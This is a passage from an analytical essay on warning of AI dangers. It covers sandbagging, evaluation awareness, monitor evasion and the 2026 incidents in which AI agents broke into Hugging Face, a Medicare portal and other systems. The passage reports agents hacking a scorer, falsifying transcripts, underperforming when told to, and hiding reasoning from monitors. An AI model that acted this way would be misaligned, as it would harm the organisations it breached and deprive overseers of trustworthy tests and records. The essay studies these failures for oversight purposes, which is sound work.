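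Some of the seven names, such as scheming, still imply an opponent with intentions. An operator can detect unauthorised resource acquisition from unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission, but to identify scheming, he has to know which goal the system is secretly pursuing. Two careful observers could therefore agree about everything a system did and still disagree about whether it was scheming.

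Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring propensity. Instead of claiming that "the system is trying to preserve itself", they could report that "the system disables its shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials under these instructions". They can repeat that measurement on the next model without agreeing about motives. Motives would still be worth investigating, because once the task is over, a system that disabled the script to finish it may behave differently from one that resists shutdown in general. But evaluators can investigate motives by running more trials under different conditions, as the researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

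### Putting capability and propensity together

Capability and propensity are separate measurements, and a system can score high on one and low on the other. The table below covers one harmful act, such as a supply chain attack that no one requested.

| | Low propensity | High propensity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low capability | Little immediate danger, but a new model could change either measurement | Frequent failed attempts, which give early warning at little cost |
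| High capability | Danger mainly from hostile users, retraining and untested situations | Completed attacks that nobody requested |

The box for low capability and high propensity is the most useful for warning, and evaluators can easily miss it. GPT-5.5 completed no supply chain attacks in the UK institute's tests, but that result alone does not show whether it never tried or tried often and failed. If it tried often, the developer would have good reason to expect trouble from a more capable successor. Evaluators should record failed attempts as carefully as successful ones.

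A developer can also reduce a system's propensity to attack and still end up with more successful attacks. Suppose a new model attempts an attack half as often as the old one, but its success rate rises from 30% to 90%. Successful attacks would increase by half. Capability tends to rise with each generation, so propensity has to fall just to keep the number of successful attacks steady, and it has to fall faster if people also use the system more.

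When the user is hostile, the system's propensity to comply with harmful requests matters far more than its propensity to attack unasked, because the user supplies the purpose. Once the weights are public, training the system to refuse offers little protection, so defenders should follow the commander's rule and assume that somebody will use the full capability.

When the danger comes from the system's own actions, a capability threshold alone is a poor guide. It treats two equally skilled models alike even if one attacked strangers in a third of its tests and the other never did. A developer might reasonably give the second model more freedom, provided the tests covered the situations it would meet. A developer that releases a new model after testing only its capabilities is assuming that its propensities are no worse than the previous model's. Grabo noticed a similar habit among analysts.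 They judged every day that a country's intentions had not changed, and said that intentions were unknowable only when something did change.

Developers may not be able to confine their systems tightly enough to make the systems' propensities irrelevant. The UK institute recommends considering isolated environments and monitoring as well as the standard safeguards, but notes that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. As a system becomes more capable, its developer therefore has to rely more on the system not trying to escape.

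## What tests miss, and whether AI systems hide their abilities

Testers can miss an AI system's abilities even if the optimist's second premise is true and nothing conceals those abilities from them. These ordinary errors need different remedies from deliberate concealment.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

A test result is a lower bound on ability, because a failure may only reflect poor instructions or tools. Elicitation means getting a system to show the most it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell when it is complete. The lower bound is reliable only for tasks like those in the test. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions may do better or worse on a real network.

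If the danger is misuse, testers only need to find the abilities an attacker could find, which may fall short of the model's true maximum. They may also have advantages he lacks. A developer can give them a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, or let them train it on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the attacker steals the model's weights, and a hostile state may have more specialists than they do.

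If the danger is a system acting on its own, testers need to do more than outperform human attackers at finding its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart note that such a system might use abilities that no tester had found. It might also acquire some during a task, because language models can learn from what they read while working. A model that narrowly failed every part of an attack in tests could learn what it lacked while attempting a real one.

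### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can distort a score in the other direction. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. The time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

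| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is more than 16 months of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Once it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

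There is no obviously right way to score a cheating attempt. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Finding faults in the software around a task is also close to hacking, so a tester worried about cyberattack should not ignore it.

METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading systems. This is sensible, but it makes the result less useful for warning, because a tester who relies on the trend to interpret an unclear result cannot also use that result to find out whether the trend has broken.

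### How gaps in testing delay a warning

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of what testers miss. They put dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and assumed that each test looks for a particular level. A system always fails tests above its true level and sometimes fails tests below it. The testers' estimate is the most severe level they have detected. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

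The probability that testers have missed a system's crossing of a danger threshold is then:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

Here r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, and the integral runs from the threshold to the system's true level. If the sensitivity is a constant k and the system is d levels past the threshold, the formula becomes e^(−kd). Testers are therefore most likely to miss a crossing just after it happens, when they most want to detect it.

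Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. They compare tests with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. They then suppose that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to design tests for worse dangers. The table gives the probability that testers still have not noticed the crossing when a system reaches level 10.

| Coverage | Sensitivity of 2 | Sensitivity of 0.5 |
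| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sensitivity at every level | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

With full coverage, testers who notice the crossing do so an average of half a level late with the better tests and one and a half levels late with the worse ones. If the threshold lies above the point where the tests become less sensitive, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% in both cases, and good tests for mild dangers do little to reduce it.

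Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing a limited testing budget between dangers just beyond what current systems can do and the threshold itself. If testers look only for the nearer dangers, their estimate falls further behind as systems improve. Testers who look only for the threshold may not see systems approaching it, and nobody will have prepared a response. The researchers recommend starting early because a late start requires more spending in less time.

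Bova and colleagues invented the numbers for illustration, and they found it difficult to estimate the sensitivity of real tests. Their model also rules out tests that make a system look too capable, but METR's experience with Sol shows that this can happen. The bigger limitation for the optimist's premise is that they represent deliberate underperformance as lower sensitivity at higher levels of danger, so in their model more testing can still make up for it. Whether it can in practice depends on how consistently the system underperforms.

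### Why repetition does not defeat concealment

Suppose one round of testing finds a real capability with probability 0.6. At least one of three independent rounds will then find it with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. But if the system withholds the capability whenever someone tests it, no number of rounds will find it. In the formula above, r(u) would be zero at every level and the probability of a miss would be 1.

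Even a modest suspicion that a model is hiding a capability limits what testers can learn from tests that find nothing. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that the model has the capability. The table shows what that probability should be after several rounds of testing find nothing.

| Rounds that find nothing | If no model would conceal it | If one in ten models with the capability would conceal it |
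| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 32% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, more testing of the same kind cannot bring the probability below about 9%. To lower it further, testers need evidence about whether the system is hiding its abilities.

Weak elicitation can have a similar effect. If every round uses the same poor instructions, the rounds are not independent, so repeating them adds little. Testers can fix this by changing the instructions or tools, but a system that hides its abilities would still fail the improved test if it recognised that it was being tested.

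An AI system that hid its abilities as an adversary conceals his forces would have to recognise tests, have some reason to underperform in them, and underperform consistently enough that testers did not find out. There is much stronger evidence that AI systems recognise tests than that they meet the other two conditions.

### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

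A model with a score of 0.89 would still make many mistakes. If its ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to recognize 95% of tests would also lead it to mistake almost half of real tasks for tests. If it underperformed every time it suspected a test, its users would probably notice.

The models may also have relied on superficial clues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 37 open-weight models whose judgements largely followed the format of the benchmark. Tests that look like ordinary work might therefore be harder to recognise. Li and colleagues measured only what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

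Researchers can also measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and counting how often it mentions being tested. This rate can rise during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, in Anthropic's training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that such remarks were very rare in OLMo-3, an open model, after the first stage of training. They became more common with training on example answers, less common with training on preferences, and more common again with reinforcement learning.

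OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates from two very different settings. Apollo used scenarios designed to provoke deception or sabotage. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and simulated what Astra would have done next.

| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
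| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

Astra mentioned tests more often than the older models in both settings, but the setting mattered more than the model. In a different kind of experiment, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Such counts are imperfect evidence of what a model has recognised, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the last row shows that models occasionally suspect a test during real work.

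### A reason to underperform

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the system does. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' own values biased their answers much less when the models were told that a prompt was part of an evaluation. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, with at most small effects on the answers. It also cites a study in which models that had learned about evaluations in training appeared to behave more safely even when they never mentioned a test.

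Most of this evidence concerns models' propensities, such as whether they behave better when observed. Sandbagging is different because the model conceals what it is able to do. Ordinary training does little to encourage sandbagging, because developers reward correct answers. Sol's cheating fits that pattern, since it raised the model's score.

A model could still come to underperform in several ways. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest that a future system might hide an ability strategically. They also describe how a model could underperform without planning to. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability might only suppress it, and training meant to stop a model refusing requests might produce poor answers instead of open refusals. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail particular tests.

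Researchers have mostly studied models that they had trained or told to underperform. These experiments show what models can do, but give little evidence of whether a model would underperform unprompted. Apollo's 2024 experiments on scheming come closer to testing this. As Bova and colleagues describe them, Apollo gave models a goal in their instructions but did not tell them to underperform, and some strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Some models also schemed without a strong instruction to put the goal first.

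That is a reason to take sandbagging seriously, but the scenarios were artificial. A model hiding a dangerous ability in an ordinary test before release, with no goal supplied by researchers, would be stronger evidence. In the closest check on Astra, the UK AI Security Institute looked for a related behaviour, unprompted sabotage of AI safety research, and found none, though this test was also a simulation.

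### Doing it consistently

To keep an ability hidden through repeated testing, a system has to conceal it almost every time. Suppose it withholds the ability in 95% of test runs, and testers find it with probability 0.6 when it doesn't. Each run then has a 3% chance of revealing the ability, and 100 independent runs have about a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. But the runs may not be independent. If the system recognises tests by their format, it may withhold the ability in every run of one test and in no run of another, so testers should vary the format as well as increase the number of runs.

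A model that hides its abilities also has to avoid revealing this in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra writes less of it and includes less information that would reveal misconduct. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught by monitors (AI systems that look for misconduct), even those looking specifically for sandbagging. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But in some cases Astra tried to evade a monitor just because it knew about it, which Sol had not done.

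OpenAI also measured how well models can control the form of their reasoning, for example by writing it in lowercase when told to. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats this ability as an early sign that models could learn to disguise their reasoning. It found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be limited mainly to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, but the range of those tasks has grown considerably.

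Losing readable reasoning would matter more for sandbagging than for most misconduct. A monitor that can see a model's actions will usually notice if the model deletes files, but a model that sandbags gives a wrong answer, as an honest model sometimes does. Readable reasoning was valuable even in July's attack on Hugging Face, where there were plenty of actions to examine. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

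These changes make good results harder to interpret. METR found Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to escape detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved much less in most of OpenAI's tests. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

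OpenAI believes better training explains the improvement, but better recognition of tests could also explain it. OpenAI tried to separate the two explanations by excluding simulated coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. Test awareness that the models mentioned is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but Astra may have recognized tests without saying so. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

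### Finding and removing sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. It trained two to underperform in certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained any of the five. The password let the researchers confirm afterwards that the sandbagging models still had their full abilities.

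In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The probes worked better than reading the answers but also raised false alarms. In the second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they identified the sandbagger they had missed. They still judged only two of the five correctly, which Taylor and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

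Later work has not produced a reliable detector either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes a statistical sign of underperformance in multiple-choice tests, but warns against relying on it alone.

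*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a more direct comparison. Researchers give a model harmless questions, first with no explanation and then with a note saying they test dangerous capabilities. They count only the questions the model got right the first time, so a large drop in accuracy suggests it is holding back. Accuracy would drop somewhat by chance, because a model that is right 80% of the time will miss some of those questions on a second attempt. The method is also harder to use for dangerous skills, since the questions may reveal what the test is for.

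Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. When Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the test, all of them returned to full performance. Training on correct answers from a different kind of test did not have this effect. Training on an answer from the same test sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was a poor way to identify the sandbagging models.

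That confusion matters less for warning than it did in the game. If one example substantially improves an honest model's score, the first test probably underestimated the model's abilities, and an attacker might be able to supply the same example. Testers need to know about the higher score whether the cause was concealment or weak elicitation. They can decide on safeguards without knowing the cause, but they will have to determine it before trusting the model to work unsupervised.

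The result comes from only a few models, all based on Llama, and from tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. Barnett and Thiergart identify a limit that better experiments would not remove. Testers can train a model on known software flaws because people can supply the correct answers. If a model could find a kind of flaw that no expert had recognised, testers would have no examples to train it on.

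## AI companies as the main watchers of their own systems

The optimist's third premise is that the people watching for danger have direct access to it. With frontier AI systems, mainly the developers' own staff have this access. They can read a system's reasoning, repeat tests on it and compare it with earlier versions, while governments depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

An intelligence service has limited access to its target, but its job is to find threats, so an officer who uncovers an enemy's plan has done well. An AI developer can examine its own systems whenever it likes, but finding a danger may delay a product, help a competitor or lead to legal action. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about a month after it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

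### What a developer gains and loses by watching itself

The best argument for AI companies watching their own systems is that some questions can be answered only with the developer's records. Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know which model the intruding agents used, or whether it was a commercial model or one with published weights. OpenAI had the transcripts that could show both.

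Developers also understand their own systems best and can react fastest. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to a breach within 48 hours.

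The main argument against self-watching is that a company bears the full cost of stopping its work but only part of the harm it might prevent. It gains financially from stopping to investigate an alert only if:

p × s × H > C

Here p is the chance that the alert is the start of a serious breach, H is the total harm the breach would do, s is the share of that harm the company would bear, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose that p is 2%, H is $100 million and C is $500,000. The expected harm is $2 million, so stopping is worthwhile for society. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is $200,000, and it saves money by carrying on. Fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation all raise s, which is one reason to hold companies responsible for breaches.

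This cannot fully explain what happened at OpenAI, because the company was also a victim. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI had its own good reasons to stop them. Its staff probably underestimated p, and a better financial incentive does not by itself correct a mistaken estimate.

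Commercial interest also makes developers likely to give better warning of their systems' capabilities than of their systems' bad propensities. A developer has reason to publicise that its system is very good at finding software flaws, because customers will pay for that skill. It has much less reason to publicise that its agents attack strangers without being asked.

Even at a company with no interest in hiding anything, staff who see models cheat on tests every day may get used to it and stop treating it as a sign of danger. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI describes combating such cheating as a constant effort and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Patching cases as they appear is sensible, but it can lead staff to close each one without asking whether the cases are getting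 worse.

### Warnings that stop inside the company

Even a developer that recognises a danger may not tell anyone who could act on it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the US government's part in an AI emergency into three steps. Officials have to receive information about the threat (detection), recognise that it is serious and pass it to senior people (escalation), and intervene in time (response). The paper uses invented scenarios to look for ways these steps could fail.

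In the first scenario, a company is using a new model to automate much of its own research. Tests suggest the model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team asks to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will get there first. Several employees are worried enough to go to the government but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

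In another scenario, a company plans to publish a model's weights, but some of its scientists doubt that the safeguards against helping with biological weapons will last. The executives side with the less worried scientists, and within months of the release somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards. In both cases, people inside the company had seen the danger in time to prevent it.

In the remaining scenario, a foreign state steals a model's weights. Intelligence services might learn of the plan by intercepting the thieves' communications, so the government could know about the danger before the company did. A company's monitoring of its own systems is weakest in this scenario because the threat comes from outside those systems.

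Wasil and colleagues also found a gap in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of certain powerful models to report the results of safety tests. If staff noticed a dangerous ability in some other way during development, the company did not have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the gap still matters to anyone drafting a replacement. OpenAI's early signs of trouble in 2026 came from security monitoring and from staff who noticed odd behaviour, so a duty to report test results might not have covered any of them.

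The scenarios are invented, so they can show how a warning could get stuck but not how often this happens or how long it lasts. The breaches of 2026 provide some evidence on both.

### How long the 2026 breaches went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools that sort security alerts, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to start an internal investigation. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, the investigation linked the company's agents to it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

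OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its side, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its own agents while the activity was still under way.

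The company had also seen warning signs long before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board. According to Axios, the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps it had found and allowed cybersecurity evaluations to resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

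The first observation therefore came about six weeks before the attack, and the alert two weeks before. OpenAI had something close to strategic warning, but it was spread across several teams, much as in Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor. An important difference is that OpenAI's teams worked for the same employer and could easily have talked to each other. Before 9/11, Langan Riekhof and Lin note, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information promptly.

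OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they received that month and how many were false alarms.

The other well-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days later. (Counting from 18 June, the date in the United States, gives 84.)

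Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the breach, then waited at least 29 more before telling the victim. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The company has since decided to notify victims even when its information is incomplete.

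The government added its own delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The agency confirmed the fault on 15 September and rated the incident's impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. That same day, an adviser to the responsible minister asked by text message whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had.

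Wasil and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure, in which an official receives a report and does not know who else needs it. The rating of "low" was reasonable as a measure of damage, since the agency found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been touched. But the incident was significant regardless of what data was involved, because an unreleased AI system had broken into a government website during a research task.

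The documents also show that governments, like companies, can have reasons to keep quiet. When a member of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing without mutual consent.

Anthropic began reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, found three breaches the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest breach dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the evaluations, and a configuration error had left its test machines connected to the internet. Help Net Security's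 *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew of the error until July.

| Breach | Who noticed first | From breach to developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | The victim | 9 days from the start of the attack | About 1 day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
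| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic, in the two cases where it had reached the victim | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |

The table partly supports both sides of the argument. In most of these cases the developer noticed what the victim had missed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. But both developers found the older breaches only when they searched their records after the Hugging Face attack. They had held the evidence for weeks or months without looking at it.

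### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Averaging the delays in the table would not reliably show how long a typical breach goes unnoticed, because the figures come from companies that searched their records and disclosed what they found. Undiscovered breaches have no measured delay, so the true delays may be much longer. The table could also overstate current delays, because searches of old records turn up old breaches and systems may now catch a breach within two days.

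The number of disclosed breaches is an even worse guide to which company is safest. Suppose one developer has ten breaches and finds nine, while another has forty and finds four. If both publish everything they find, the first will look more than twice as dangerous. A government that punished companies based on their published totals would discourage them from looking for breaches.

The choice of denominator also affects how rare the breaches found in Anthropic's search appear. Its first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the three breaches involved six of them, or about one run in 23,500. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found only one more case. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes this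 fourth case as another instance of unauthorised access to outside systems. Most of the 481 million transcripts may have given the model no opportunity to gain such access, so dividing four cases by that total could understate how often a model does so when it can. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are better evidence of one weak arrangement than of how Claude behaves in general.

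OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and is still spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Any earlier incidents will remain unknown unless OpenAI extends the review or a victim finds the evidence. Meta, a third company, has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

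### The Challenger comparison

Sociologists who study accidents have much more to say than historians of surprise attack about organisations harmed by something they built, own and can inspect. Their best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had first seen damage to such a seal in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight.

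The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. She rejected the common assumption that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. Each acceptance then became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Schedules and budgets mattered mainly because they shaped what seemed reasonable to people who believed they were being careful.

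She also described "structural secrecy". In a large organisation, dividing work and summarising reports for senior staff can keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even if nobody hides anything.

Structural secrecy fits OpenAI's experience well. One team knew about the message board in May, but the leaders dealing with the July outage did not. Normalisation is harder to establish. The decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June looks like an example, but a single decision is weak evidence of a habit, and the whole episode lasted weeks, whereas NASA's lasted years. Anthropic's case fits neither idea, because nobody had noticed the faulty internet connection.

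The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers eventually overruled them. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's staff faced a similar question in June when they considered whether the evaluation needed to stop. A developer could reverse the burden of proof by suspending a test whenever an agent leaves its permitted area and resuming only when somebody gives a good reason. Every false alarm would then delay the test, so a company should choose the rule before it has a deadline to meet.

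Challenger also shows the danger of looking only at failures. In the debate before the launch, seal damage seemed to have no clear link to temperature, because it had occurred on warm days too. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights with no damage. Only four of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had damaged a seal, while every colder launch had. For the same reason, developers need records of uneventful runs to learn which conditions make their agents dangerous. OpenAI did something like this after the attack. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those made up only 22% of the test's 898 tasks, so apparently impossible tasks are worth watching.

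The comparison with accidents fails on concealment, because an AI agent, unlike a rubber seal, can alter the records of its own inspection. In the Hugging Face attack, agents researched ways to change their transcripts because they thought an automated scorer would check them for cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and METR reported no wider plan to deceive OpenAI, but the false entries could still mislead a human reader. Accident research is therefore the better guide to why OpenAI's staff missed the early signs, while intelligence history is the better guide to how far they should trust the records.

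### What an invited investigator could examine

METR's report is the fullest outside account of the attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. When they complained that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided more.

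In July OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Within weeks METR, an outside team, found that the agents could already produce the answers they needed. They had attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make it accept their answers as honestly found. This motive is more worrying for anyone who relies on test scores.

The investigation covered much less than its findings might suggest. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's response was also out of scope. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but it was not asked why OpenAI had failed to notice. That question matters more for warning, and the public has only OpenAI's answer to it.

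OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for its experiments. There was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

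METR depends on good relations with developers, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They were unusually frank in writing that this concern affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. METR also wants something closer to this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.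 METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which may have encouraged the behaviour behind the attack. An investigator with only a week of transcripts, and no access to training data, could describe that behaviour but not trace its cause.

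### Putting an evaluator inside

Investigating a disaster can prevent the next one but comes too late to warn of the first, so Wasil and colleagues recommend placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and see security information that outsiders do not. They also propose regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and drills to check that messages reach the right people.

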